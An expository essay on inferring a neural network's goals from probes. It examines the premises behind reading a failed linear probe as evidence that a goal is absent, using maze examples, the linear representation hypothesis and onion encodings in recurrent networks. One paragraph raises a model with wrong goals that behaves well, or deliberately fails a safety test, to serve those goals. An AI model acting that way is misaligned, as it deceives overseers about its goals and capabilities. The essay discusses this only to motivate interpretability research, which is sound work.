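# Linearity as an assumption when inferring a neural network's goals from probes

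## How a failed probe is supposed to count against a goal

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Its *activation* at a given layer and position is the vector of numbers it holds there while processing an input. To investigate whether a network has a particular goal, researchers can train a *probe*, a second, much simpler program, to recover information about that goal from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contained that information. If it fails, researchers may be tempted to conclude that the network doesn't have the goal.

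A failed probe counts against a goal only under several assumptions, and the most problematic is that the network would represent the goal linearly. Most probes are linear, so they can only find information that lies along straight lines in the space of activations, but a network need not store its information that way.

### A mouse, a probe and an intervention

Suppose a network steers a simulated mouse through a maze with cheese at the end of either the left or right arm. One of the network's layers has only two units, so each activation in that layer is a point (a₁, a₂) on a plane. A *feature* is a property or variable that an activation may encode, and the feature of interest here is which side the cheese is on.

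A *linear probe* reads a feature from activations by weighted sums alone. For the mouse it computes

s = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + b

and outputs "right" when s is above zero and "left" when it is below. A researcher trains it by running the mouse through many mazes, recording the activation and the true side of the cheese each time, and adjusting w₁, w₂ and b until the outputs match the truth as often as possible. The test then uses fresh mazes. If a₁ sits near +1 whenever the cheese is on the right and near −1 whenever it is on the left, the job is easy: w₁ = 1, and everything else zero. The weights pick out a *direction*, a single line through activation space, and the position of an activation along that line gives the side of the cheese. A feature with many possible values may need several directions, which together span a flat region called a *linear subspace*.

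In a different network for the mouse, a₁ and a₂ are each either +1 or −1, and their signs agree when the cheese is on the right and differ when it is on the left. Together they still determine the side. But the two "right" points, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), are at opposite corners of a square, with the two "left" points at the other corners, so no straight line separates the pairs. The best line classifies three of the four points correctly. Logistic regression, a common way to train a linear probe, does worse. On evenly balanced data, it ends with every weight at zero and predicts no better than chance.

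A *nonlinear probe*, a readout with at least one nonlinear layer, can detect whether the signs of a₁ and a₂ agree. It is usually a small multilayer perceptron (MLP), and for this mouse two hidden units are enough. One outputs a₁ + a₂ when that sum is positive, the other outputs −(a₁ + a₂) when that is positive, and each outputs zero otherwise. Their total is 2 when the signs agree and 0 when they differ, so a cut-off at 1 always gives the right answer.

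As Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, success with either kind of probe establishes only a correlation, and correlations are easy to find. The rest of the network may not use the pattern the probe found. Researchers therefore add an *intervention*, deliberately changing an activation to see whether the network's output changes as predicted. With the first mouse, the researcher leaves the cheese on the left and switches a₁ from −1 to +1. If the mouse turns right, a₁ steers it, but if it still goes left, the probe found only a correlation.

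Chalmers connects probes and interventions to two old ideas about what makes an internal state represent something. The first is that the state carries information about what causes it, which is what probes test for. The second is that the system uses the state to guide what it does, which is what interventions test for. The difference matters for goals because philosophers usually explain desire mostly in terms of what it leads a system to do. Roughly, a system desires an outcome when it acts in ways that would bring the outcome about if its beliefs were true.

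### Why look inside at all

The obvious way to find out a system's goals is to watch what it does. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) examines a behavioural definition of goal-directedness by MacDermott and colleagues (2024). Under this definition, a decision is goal-directed towards a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes) to the extent that one can predict the decision well by assuming it maximises that function. A mouse that heads steadily for the cheese therefore scores higher than one that wanders at random.

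The same run through the maze is consistent with many goals. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, or it may want to claim the cheese now and eat it later. Rajcic and Søgaard generalise this: for any goal made up of conditions p₁ to pₙ, there is a more specific one that adds a condition pₙ₊₁, and behaviour that satisfies both can't distinguish them. Some environments make goals even harder to tell apart. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it moves, a mouse that wants to reach the black hole behaves just like one that doesn't care.

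Better-designed behavioural experiments help show whether an agent has a goal. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe a classic test from animal psychology in which a rat learns to find water in a maze and the experimenter then moves the water. Psychologists credit the rat with a goal if it stops going to the old spot after very little retraining, and attribute its behaviour to habit if it keeps going. Amin and Singh (2016) show theoretically that behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but their result requires, among other things, that the agent behaves optimally and generalises perfectly. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, think agents built on language models are unlikely to meet such conditions.

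Arghal and colleagues give two further reasons for looking inside an agent. The first is that an agent that keeps failing to reach a target may have the goal but lack the skill to achieve it, so failure is weak evidence that the goal is missing. Everitt and colleagues (2025) partly address this by first measuring an agent's abilities and then measuring how much of that ability it applies to the task. The second, more worrying reason is that a system with the wrong goals might behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, whenever doing so serves those goals, which makes good behavior not very reassuring.

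Finding a concept inside a network falls well short of finding a goal. Chalmers notes that a network in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active might be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even finding a complete proposition doesn't show the network's attitude towards it, since the network could believe that a war has broken out or have a war as its goal. The same problem arises in the maze. A mouse that hates cheese needs to keep track of it as carefully as one that loves it, so a probe for the side the cheese is on would succeed on both.

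A few researchers have tried to read goal-directedness itself from activations. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, Xu and Rivera (2024) trained classifiers to distinguish the activations of models trained on sparse signals from those of models trained on dense ones, on the theory that sparse signals produce goal-directed models. More often, researchers probe for something a model would need to pursue a goal, such as the location of a target or the next few steps of a plan.

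### The argument, premise by premise

Written out in full, the inference from a failed probe to a missing goal G runs like this:

1. If the network has G, some internal state encodes G. (The *representation premise*.)
2. If some internal state encodes G, the network encodes it linearly at the place examined. (The *linearity premise*.)
3. If the network encodes G linearly there, this probe, trained on this variable and these data, will find it. (The *detection premise*.)
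4. The probe does not find it.
5. So the network does not have G.

In step 4, a probe or search gives a *null result*, meaning that it does no better than a baseline such as always guessing the most common answer. The linearity premise is closely related to the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode features as directions.

The argument is valid. Its premises say that G implies an encoding, that the encoding is linear, and that a probe will succeed if it is. If the probe fails, it follows that there is no linear encoding, therefore no encoding at all, and therefore no G. Anyone who accepts steps 1 to 4 has to accept step 5.

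The researcher has observed only step 4, the probe's failure. This observation contradicts the combination of four claims: the network has G, goals have encodings, the encoding is linear here, and the probe would find it. At least one of them is false, but the experiment doesn't show which. Concluding that the network lacks G assumes that the other three claims are true.

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that a physicist never tests a hypothesis alone. To derive a prediction from it, she needs other premises, such as those about her instruments and the rest of physics. Philosophers now call these *auxiliary assumptions*. One of Duhem's examples was the theory that light consists of particles. Newton's version implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but Léon Foucault's experiment showed that it travels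 more slowly. Many physicists thought this refuted the particle theory. Duhem replied that Foucault had refuted the whole group of propositions from which Newton's followers derived the prediction, and that someone might still keep the particles and change something else. Physics did later bring back particles of light, in a very different theory. W. V. Quine went further in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), arguing that experience tests our statements about the world only as a group, so that in principle any of them can be revised.

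This isn't a licence to ignore failed experiments. Duhem thought that scientists do find out which premise to give up, by using what he called good sense. For probes, a little arithmetic shows what good sense has to weigh. Suppose a researcher starts at even odds that the network has G. Let r be the probability that a network with G encodes it, l the probability that it then encodes it linearly at the place examined, and d the probability that the probe then finds it. To keep things simple, suppose that the probe never succeeds in any other way. After a failure, Bayes's rule gives

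P(G | failure) = (1 − rld) / (2 − rld).

If all three numbers are 1, the failure reduces the probability of G to zero, as in the argument above. If all three are 0.9, it reduces the probability from 50% to about 21%. If l is 0.5 and the others are 0.9, the probability falls only to about 37%. If r is also 0.5, it falls only to about 44%, so the researcher has learned almost nothing about G. These invented numbers illustrate how much two doubtful premises can weaken the evidence from a null result.

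Nobody can prove the three premises for a large network, but using them shouldn't require proof. They only need to be *defeasible*, which means reasonable to accept by default and to withdraw when specific contrary evidence appears. For example, it is reasonable to assume that a bird can fly until you learn that it is a penguin. The main task is to learn what kinds of evidence should lead us to withdraw the premises.

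How much a failed probe shows also depends on the conclusion the researcher wants to draw. It bears most directly on the claim that the network encodes this variable linearly *at this layer and position*. Anyone who still holds that claim has to doubt the probe or its training data. But the claim is narrow, and information can be easier to decode at some points than at others. Arghal and colleagues found a map of their agent's surroundings easier to decode before the agent had reasoned about its move than afterwards. To conclude that the network lacks *this goal* anywhere, a researcher has to search the other places where it might be encoded, and assume that the goal would be encoded at all. The claim that the network has *no goal at all* is much harder to support, because it requires a list of every goal the network might have. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that such lists are possible outside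 toy cases. They imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. A probe for "cheese" might find nothing in that mouse, even though the mouse has a goal.

### Must a network represent its goals?

In the 1970s, the philosopher Daniel Dennett used an example from computer chess to explain how a system could pursue a goal that nothing inside it encodes. His example challenges the representation premise, which looks like the safest of the three.

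Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program by saying "it thinks it should get its queen out early." He tells the story in "A Cure for the Common Code?", his review of Jerry Fodor's book *The Language of Thought* (1975), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* quotes the passage in full. The remark was useful because an opponent could rely on it and expect to chase the queen around the board. The rival program had many levels of explicit representation, but nothing in them meant anything like "I should get my queen out early", and the tendency emerged from the rest of the computation.

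In the original remark, the program "thinks it should" bring the queen out. Chandler (2000), in *On Being Inexplicit*, argues that the program is better understood as *wanting* its queen out early, and passes on a suggestion by the philosopher Robert Cummins about how this could happen. Suppose the program prefers moving low-value pieces to moving high-value ones, and prefers aggressive moves to quiet ones. Early in a game, pawns and other minor pieces have few aggressive moves, so the preference for aggression repeatedly outweighs the other and favours moving a powerful piece. The program then brings its queen out early, although neither preference is about queens or the opening.

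In a neural network with the same habits, probes for the value of a piece or the aggressiveness of a move ought to succeed. A probe for the policy "queen out early" would fail because nothing in the network represents that policy. An investigator who relied on the representation premise would then conclude that the network had no such policy, even as its opponents kept profiting from chasing its queen. A probe for a related variable could wrongly suggest that the network does represent the policy. For example, a probe trained to predict whether the queen will move within the next three turns might do very well because the position on the board largely determines the answer.

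Fodor held that thinking consists of operations on sentence-like symbols in the head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his side's reply to the chess example as a distinction between a program's rules and its data. Fodor's theory requires explicit representation of the data, the structures that a system manipulates, such as the chess program's record of the board. The rules can be explicit but don't have to be, and some rules in any computer must be hard-wired for it to run at all. "Queen out early" counts as a rule, so the chess program is not a counterexample to the theory.

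This works as a defence of Fodor, but it doesn't help someone with a failed probe, because it concedes that a system can reliably operate on a policy with no internal state whose content is that policy. If the goals that matter most in a network are built in like rules, then even Fodor, the leading champion of inner representation, gives no reason to expect a state for the probe to find. Fodor also had a stricter idea, which Chandler reports under the slogan "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". On this view, talk of beliefs and desires properly *explains* behaviour only where there are internal states with the right content, and the remaining cases are loose talk, much as people once called all sorts of impure liquids "water". This keeps the representation premise, but only by making it true by definition. Bringing the queen out early then doesn't count as a goal, and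 a null result is correct evidence that the goal is absent, although an opponent still has to know that the queen tends to come out early.

Chandler prefers to keep the word "desire" but change what it refers to. On his account, a system tacitly desires an outcome when one of its traits has the *function* of producing that outcome and no separate internal state has the function of activating that trait. For example, some fungi kill roundworms by closing a loop around them when they brush past. People naturally say that the fungus wants to eat the worm, although all it has inside is a trigger. Because the account requires a function, it doesn't imply that planets desire their orbits. This requirement also makes the chess case less secure than it looks, because a rival's complaint suggests that nobody designed the program to expose its queen, and a side effect isn't a function. For a trained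 network, the natural place to look for functions is the training process, which may reward an outcome for millions of steps without producing any state that represents it.

A probe may also miss a goal because the network always has it. Chalmers separates *occurrent* attitudes, which are active at a given moment, from *dispositional* ones, which a system has all along, as a sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, he expects to find occurrent attitudes in the activations and dispositional ones in the weights, the numbers set by training. Probes usually read activations, and they learn from examples where a feature is present and examples where it is absent. If a network has a goal whatever the input, there are no examples where the goal is absent. A researcher can vary where the cheese is, but needs a second network for comparison to vary whether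 the mouse likes cheese.

### Goals as patterns and goals as states

Dennett generalised from cases like the queen to a view that philosophers call *interpretationism*. On this view, a system has beliefs and desires to the extent that ascribing them helps someone explain and predict its behaviour, and no particular internal state has to correspond to each one. *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (Goldstein and Lederman, 2025) takes this approach to chatbots. For an interpretationist, the representation premise is false as a general claim, so a null result is evidence against one account of the mechanism but not against the goal.

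One objection to interpretationism is that it gives up what safety researchers need, a way to catch a system that behaves well now but may not later. Interpretationists can reasonably reply that the relevant pattern of behaviour includes what the system *would* do in untested circumstances, so a hidden goal shows up there. But researchers can't test every circumstance, and internal evidence is one of the few guides to what the system would do in the rest. Some versions of interpretationism also allow such evidence. As Chalmers recounts, Donald Davidson allowed the interpreter only the facts about behaviour, whereas David Lewis allowed all the physical facts about a person, including internal ones. On Lewis's version, a null result from a probe can count as evidence about a goal, alongside other evidence.

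Rajcic and Søgaard go further than most and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively at all. Their first argument against the representation premise is that different systems, or different algorithms in one system, can realise the same goal in radically different ways, so there may be no common internal signature for a probe to learn. They also argue that part of what fixes a goal may lie outside the system, as with the mouse and its yellow thing. Finally, they cite El-Gaby and colleagues (2024), who found neurons in mice that track *progress* through a task, and they take this to show that a mouse needn't represent the goal explicitly in order to reach it. This finding may be less damaging than it sounds, because the brain still encodes progress. The lesson for probing may only be that a researcher who trains the probe on the goal's location has picked the wrong variable.

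Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks. They then trained linear and nonlinear probes to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Both kinds of probe performed at chance. They acknowledge that the probes' built-in biases might be responsible, but favour a deeper explanation, that networks do not directly encode goals.

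The experiment supports much less than that. Its probes read weights, so it bears only indirectly on probes that read activations. More importantly, the experimenters knew which task every network had learned, because they had trained the networks themselves. If a learned task counts as a goal, then every network had one and the probes missed it every time, so the experiment is a good example of a null result that doesn't show a goal is missing. It doesn't answer Duhem's question, though. The networks may have had no common encoding of their task, as Rajcic and Søgaard believe, or they may have had one that these probes, with these data, couldn't extract.

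Abel and Ho treat goals as representations with two characteristic properties. Goals control behaviour, pushing it towards whatever makes success likely. They are also compositional, meaning that they combine with each other and with knowledge about the world. For example, someone who wants to run a marathon and avoid injury will start stretching on learning that stretching helps. These properties distinguish goals from desires, which may never affect behaviour, and from habits, which may not be rational. Abel and Ho don't offer them as a strict definition. But if goals are like this, the premise that a system with a goal represents it is close to being part of what "goal" means, and a null result from a probe can begin to count against a goal.

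A failed probe can only begin to count against a goal, because Abel and Ho also separate a goal's form from its meaning, as linguists separate syntax from semantics. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards, the rewards are the form, and the meaning is the ranking of possible ways of behaving that those rewards produce. Very different forms can share a meaning. Their example is a person who wants to eat out less and could instead adopt the goal of cooking at home more. The behaviour is much the same, but the second goal is easier to plan with, because thinking of one dish to cook is simpler than thinking of all the restaurants to avoid.

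If a utility function u captures an agent's preferences over gambles, so does au + b for any positive a and any b. A linear probe can accommodate this change because its weights absorb the scaling and the shift. *Reward shaping* is harder for it to accommodate. One form assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for each move the new state's potential minus the old state's. Ng and colleagues (1999) proved that such additions leave the best behaviour unchanged, provided that the new state's potential is discounted when the agent discounts later rewards.

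Suppose a mouse starts in a corridor three steps from the cheese and loses one point for every step until it arrives. If Φ is minus the distance to the cheese, the shaped reward is 0 for a step towards the cheese and −2 for a step away. A mouse that arrives after N steps scores −N under the original rewards and −N + 3 under the shaped ones, so every successful route gains the same three points and the shortest is still the best. Behaviour therefore could not reveal any difference between the goals of a mouse with the original rewards and a mouse with the shaped ones. But the original reward is −1 at every step, which leaves a probe nothing to distinguish, while the shaped reward changes with the direction of the step. A probe trained to find one format could fail completely on a network that uses the other, and that failure would rule out at most one way of representing the goal.

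Chalmers takes a position between the two camps. He wants to describe AI systems in terms of goals and beliefs, and he thinks internal mechanisms are evidence about both. But he also says that a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees, and he denies that having such attitudes requires a language of thought or an architecture built around belief and desire. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, similarly consider both internal representations and dispositions to act in asking whether chatbots have beliefs and desires. On such a mixed view, a failed probe is evidence against a goal, but evidence from interventions or behaviour that the network uses the goal can outweigh it.

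Chalmers cautions that probes suit belief-like states better than goals, because a researcher can label the training examples for a belief by checking the facts, such as whether the cheese is on the left. Labels for goals would have to come from independent information about what the system wants, which is usually what is in dispute.

A failed probe is easier to interpret when it looks for information the network needs to pursue a goal, instead of the goal itself. Suppose a network controls a mouse that finds the cheese in whichever arm of a maze it lies. Whether or not the mouse wants the cheese, the network must represent which side the cheese is on. If the mouse's turns depend on the cheese's location and every path from input to output runs through one layer, the activations at that layer have to differ between left and right. The representation premise is therefore almost certainly true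 for this variable, so if a linear probe fails to find it, either the network doesn't encode it linearly or the probe missed a linear encoding.

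## What the linear representation hypothesis says

Researchers who assume that a network encodes a variable linearly usually appeal to the linear representation hypothesis (LRH). The idea grew out of work on word embeddings, which turn each word into a vector. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" was roughly the same as the difference between those for "man" and "woman", which suggested that a single direction led from male words to female ones. The name caught on later. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found that only five papers had used the phrase by the end of 2022, but 612 had by December 2025. These papers don't all use it in the same sense, and most versions of the LRH can't support the linearity premise.

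### Features as directions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, popularised the hypothesis as the claim that networks represent features of their input as "directions in activation space". When several features are present, the activation is a sum:

x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

Here Wᵢ is the direction for feature i, and xᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. If "French" has the direction (1, 0, 0) and "question" has (0, 1, 1), a text that is French with strength 2 and a question with strength 1 produces the activation (2, 1, 1). A network can store more features than it has units by letting the directions overlap, which Elhage and colleagues call *superposition*.

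It is hard to know what would refute the linear representation hypothesis (LRH), because it doesn't specify how many features it covers. Similarly, nobody gives up the claim that "dogs have four legs" after meeting a three-legged dog. In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguished a weak LRH, which covers "some or many" of the features that networks use, from a strong LRH, which covers "all (or the vast majority of)" them.

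Lee and colleagues shorten these to "some" and "all", which changes what counts as a refutation. A single nonlinear feature refutes a claim about all features, and Lee and colleagues list six papers that report counterexamples. Refuting a claim about the vast majority requires counting features, but there is no agreed way to count them. Smith imagines a network that represents coloured shapes, with three colours and three shapes. A tool for cataloguing its features might report six, one for each colour and each shape, or nine, one for each combination.

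The weak LRH is true, since researchers have found many features that lie along directions, such as the sentiment of film reviews and the latitude of cities. But it's almost impossible to refute, because it is only about some features. A feature that doesn't lie along a direction doesn't contradict it, and only a survey of every feature in every network could show it to be false. For the same reason, the weak LRH doesn't predict whether the next feature a researcher looks at will lie along a direction.

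Lee and colleagues add that results don't transfer easily even between features with the same name. One group of researchers studied gender using word pairs such as "king" and "queen", and another studied gender bias in sentences such as "I asked the nurse a question". Finding a direction for the word pairs gives little reason to expect one for the bias. Results may also fail to transfer from one model to its successor, a problem physicists don't have, since they keep studying the same universe.

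It's easy to collect evidence for the weak form, that some concepts are represented linearly, and then rely on the strong form, that all are. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) defines the LRH as the claim that language models represent meaningful concepts as approximately linear directions, without specifying whether it means all concepts or some, and describes the evidence as overwhelmingly supportive. This is a fair description of the evidence for the weak form. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) more carefully conclude that the LRH is a useful approximation in some settings and not a universal law.

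### Adding and scaling

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. This seems to conflict with the claim that every feature is a direction, since a direction is one-dimensional. In response, Chris Olah, who had helped write the original definition, acknowledged in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the definition had treated two different claims as one. The first is that features are one-dimensional, and the second is that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Olah thinks the second is the one that matters.

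Olah's mathematical version has two conditions. Under *composition as addition*, the activation for several features is the sum of their vectors. Under *intensity as scaling*, a feature more strongly present has the same vector multiplied by a larger number. Both conditions allow a feature to have more than one dimension. In a two-dimensional feature for the days of the week, for example, the vector's angle could determine the day and its length how strongly that day is present.

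A researcher could refute this version for a given feature by showing that its vector doesn't simply add to the others, or that the vector's length carries something other than intensity. Some recurrent networks encode a token's position in a sequence in concentric layers, so lengthening the vector changes the encoded position rather than its intensity. Olah thinks interpretability researchers could adapt to multidimensional features with little trouble, but that a widespread failure of mathematical linearity would send them "back to the drawing board".

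He also argues that older evidence from probes remains valid under the new definition. If a researcher picks a single property in advance, such as "it is Tuesday", that property still corresponds to a direction, the ray from zero through the point for Tuesday. This seems to help the argument about goals, since a goal could be one such property, but it doesn't establish that a probe can read the property.

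### Linearity for pairs of words

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, defined linearity using *counterfactual pairs*, words that differ in one concept, as "king" and "queen" differ in gender. They distinguished three notions that researchers had been using without a clear account of how they relate:

- In the *subspace* version, the differences between the vectors in each pair all lie along one direction. Pairs whose differences point in unrelated directions would refute it.
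- In the *measurement* version, a linear probe can measure the concept. If no weighted sum can do this, the claim is false.
- In the *intervention* version, adding a fixed vector to the activation changes the concept in the output. After "He is the", the right vector should make the model prefer "queen" to "king". The claim fails if the preference doesn't change, or if unrelated concepts change with it.

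Park and colleagues showed that these versions fit together if one measures angles between vectors in a suitable way. Their proof relies on the last step of a language model, which scores each possible next word by multiplying the final activation by a vector for that word. If h(x) is the final activation for the text x, and u(y) is the vector for the word y, then

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = h(x) · (u(queen) − u(king)).

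The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the numbers in h(x), so the architecture guarantees that a linear probe at the final layer can read the model's preference between two words. The guarantee doesn't extend to earlier layers, although Lee and colleagues report that experiments often find the clearest linear structure in the middle of a network.

Goals don't fit this framework well. Nguyen and Leng (2025) point out in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* that it covers only two-valued concepts that a pair of single words (strictly, tokens) can distinguish. Truthfulness, they note, has no such pair. It's also hard to find two words that differ only in whether the model wants to deceive its user. Even a good pair can be ambiguous, since "king" and "queen" differ in gender but are also different chess pieces.

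### One model, one layer, one feature

Lee and colleagues think that asking whether the LRH is true is a badly formed question. The answer may depend on the model M, the location l in the network, the feature f and the distribution D of inputs. Their proposed definition fixes all four. With the notation slightly simplified, a feature is linearly represented if there are weights W and a constant b such that

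E[ ℓ( W h(x) + b, y(x) ) ] ≤ ε.

Here x is an input drawn from D, h(x) is the activation that M produces at l, and y(x) is the true value of the feature. The linear probe outputs W h(x) + b. The loss ℓ measures how far that output is from y(x), E is the average over inputs, and ε is the largest average loss the researcher will accept.

For the mouse in the maze, x is a maze and y(x) is the side the cheese is on. The loss is 1 when the probe picks the wrong side and 0 otherwise, so the average loss is the error rate. A tolerance of 0.05 requires 95% accuracy. The mouse with one unit for the side of the cheese meets this requirement easily. For the mouse that encodes the side in whether two signs agree, the best line gets a quarter of the cases wrong, so the side is not linearly represented at any tolerance below 0.25.

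Changing any of the four settings can change the result. Lee and colleagues illustrate the effect of the inputs with GloVe, a set of word embeddings that reportedly scored 75% on one analogy test but below 30% on a larger one. The layer matters too. In a 28-layer model, probes and interventions for properties such as truthfulness and sycophancy worked best at layer 15.

The tolerance should be stricter than the error rate of always guessing the most common answer. If the cheese is on the right in 96% of mazes, a probe with all its weights at zero can answer "right" every time and meet a tolerance of 0.05 without using the activation.

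The definition also requires only that suitable weights *exist*. A probe that succeeds on fresh inputs shows that they do, but a probe can fail even when they exist. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) describes one way this can happen. If every value in a unit shrinks to a hundredth of its size, multiplying that unit's weight by a hundred cancels the change, so the information is as linearly readable as before. But researchers often train probes with a penalty on large weights, which can prevent the weight from growing enough. In that case the detection premise fails, but the linearity premise may still be true.

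The second condition in Lee and colleagues' definition concerns *use*, which requires an intervention. A network uses the linear representation of a feature that meets the first condition if changing that representation alters the output the way a change in the feature itself would.

Under this definition, a feature counts as used only if it is linearly represented. The mouse with the two signs depends on them for every turn, but the side its cheese is on is not linearly represented, so it cannot count as used. A researcher who found neither a linear representation of that side nor an effect from linear interventions might conclude that the network ignores the cheese, even though the mouse finds it every time.

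### How researchers use the hypothesis

Lee and colleagues also sorted 67 papers by what they do with the LRH, with some papers in more than one group. Eleven give supporting examples, six give counterexamples and only one investigates when the hypothesis holds. The largest group, with 38 papers, assumes the LRH to justify linear tools such as probes and steering vectors. Two of the 38 also provide evidence for it. The practice has continued. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) calls linear directions for concepts "a foundational assumption" of steering and many other techniques.

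If a linear probe succeeds, the information was linearly readable, whether or not other features are, so relying on an untested assumption isn't always a mistake. The assumption is needed only to interpret a probe's failure. Some researchers also choose linear probes for a reason unrelated to the LRH. In 2019, for instance, Hewitt and Manning used one to recover the grammatical structure of sentences because a more powerful probe might have learned to parse the sentences itself. Lee and colleagues argue that the 38 papers' findings remain valid as observations, but that the justification for the papers' methods is weaker when nobody has tested the assumption or tried nonlinear alternatives.

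### Encoding and readability

A network encodes its features linearly if each activation is a sum of feature vectors. The features are linearly *readable* if weighted sums of the activation can recover their values. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that linear encoding doesn't imply linear readability. This contradicts Elhage and colleagues, who wrote that linear representations make features "linearly accessible" because a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in a single step.

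Suppose a layer has only one unit, with the activation

a = c + 2r,

where c is 1 if there is a cat in the maze and r is 1 if the cheese is on the right, and each is 0 otherwise. Both features add a fixed amount to the activation, so the encoding is perfectly linear. A cut-off at 1.5 reads the side of the cheese. But as the activation rises from 0 to 3, the cat is absent, present, absent and present again, and no single cut-off can track that. If all four cases are equally common, logistic regression puts its cut-off in the middle and predicts the cat no better than chance, while a small nonlinear probe could get it right every time. An intervention would also work, because adding 1 to the activation for a maze without a cat gives exactly the activation for the same maze with a cat.

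Real layers have thousands of units, and only a small fraction of a network's features are likely to be present in any one input. Garg and colleagues calculate how many units such a layer needs. Suppose there are m features, of which at most k are active at once. When a linear probe reads one of them, each of the others that is active can add a little interference. To keep the total error below ε, it is enough to keep the interference from each below ε/k. Random directions can meet this requirement for every pair of features if the number of units is around

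k² log m / ε².

Their main result is that no other arrangement does much better. The number of units needed for linear readout grows roughly with the square of the number of features active at once, while for nonlinear readout it grows only in proportion to that number. Doubling the number of active features therefore requires about four times as many units for linear readout and about twice as many for nonlinear readout. A layer between these two sizes can encode every feature linearly and still be too small for linear probes to read all of them accurately. Adding a cut-off to each probe, as a classifier does, doesn't change this much.

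This result concerns reading every feature accurately on every allowed input, so it doesn't show that goals are likely to be unreadable. A network might give an important variable a direction with unusually little interference from other features. The result is also partly good news for linear probes, because the number of units needed depends on the total number of features only through its logarithm. A layer can therefore store exponentially more features than it has units and keep them all linearly readable, as long as few are active at once.

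The direction that reads a feature can differ from the direction that encodes it. Suppose a network encodes "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (1, 1). A probe with weights (1, −1) reads "cat" perfectly, because "happy" contributes 1 − 1 = 0 to its output. But adding (1, −1) to an activation increases "cat" by two and reduces "happy" by one. Garg and colleagues construct cases in which the two directions for a feature are almost at right angles. If a researcher adds a probe's weights to an activation and the network's output doesn't change as expected, the network may still use the feature, because the weights may have been the wrong vector to add.

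### What the argument about goals needs

The linearity premise in the argument from a failed probe has to mean that the goal G would be linearly *readable* at the place examined, because a linear encoding like the one for the cat would not help the probe.

The strong LRH would establish that a goal is linearly readable if it covered every feature and guaranteed readability, but the counterexamples show that some features are not linear. Smith's version, which covers the "vast majority" of features, would at least make a linear goal probable. If 95% of features were linearly readable and G were a typical feature, a researcher could set the probability l in the earlier calculation at 0.95. But nobody has measured such a percentage, and goals may not be typical. Most of the successes that Lee and colleagues list concern variables that are easy to label, such as gender, sentiment and geography,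 whereas goals are hard to label. The weak LRH doesn't help, because it is compatible with any value of l.

The argument depends on a *local linearity claim*, which is about one named feature in one model, at one layer and on one distribution of inputs. For a goal G, the claim must be that if the network encodes G, then some weighted sum of its activations at this layer approximates G to within ε on these inputs. This doesn't cover most of the network's features, so it could be true even if the strong LRH is false.

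The local claim is difficult to test directly, because a linear probe could fail either because the network lacks the goal or because it encodes the goal nonlinearly. In the comments on his essay, Smith agreed that it is hard to devise experiments that test the LRH in isolation, and suggested that researchers make this a higher priority. Evidence for the local claim has to come from other cases, such as networks already known to have the goal, or other variables in the same network. One such variable is which side the cheese is on, which the network has to encode if the mouse reliably finds the cheese. If nonlinear probes can recover this variable but good linear ones can't, there is reason to doubt that the same network would encode a goal linearly.

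## Onion encodings in recurrent networks

A network that reads a list and then repeats it has to store the list in between. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to repeat lists of up to nine tokens. Their 64-unit networks repeated 97% of new lists correctly, but linear probes trained to recover the lists from the networks' activations got only 1% right. They must have encoded the lists, so the linearity premise was false for these networks.

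The researchers' MLP probes recovered only 4% of the lists, so switching to a nonlinear probe doesn't always solve the problem. This case is more worrying than the example of the mouse whose cheese depends on whether two signs agree, because an MLP with two hidden units can decode that code.

This encoding is called an *onion representation*. The network stores each token in its own layer and has to peel off the outer layers to reach the inner ones. The layers differ in magnitude (how large the numbers are), whereas a linear probe detects differences in direction.

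### Storing several things in one number

The number 0.731 holds three digits at once:

0.731 = 7 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.001.

Suppose a layer has a single unit, whose activation a stores three-digit codes in this way. A linear probe can only compute wa + b, which rises steadily, falls steadily or stays constant as a increases. It can recover the first digit, because 10a − 0.495 always rounds to that digit. But the second digit climbs from 0 to 9 and then starts again (it is 9 in 0.791 and 0 in 0.801), and no choice of w and b can reproduce this pattern. If all thousand codes are equally common, the best linear probe accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the second digit.

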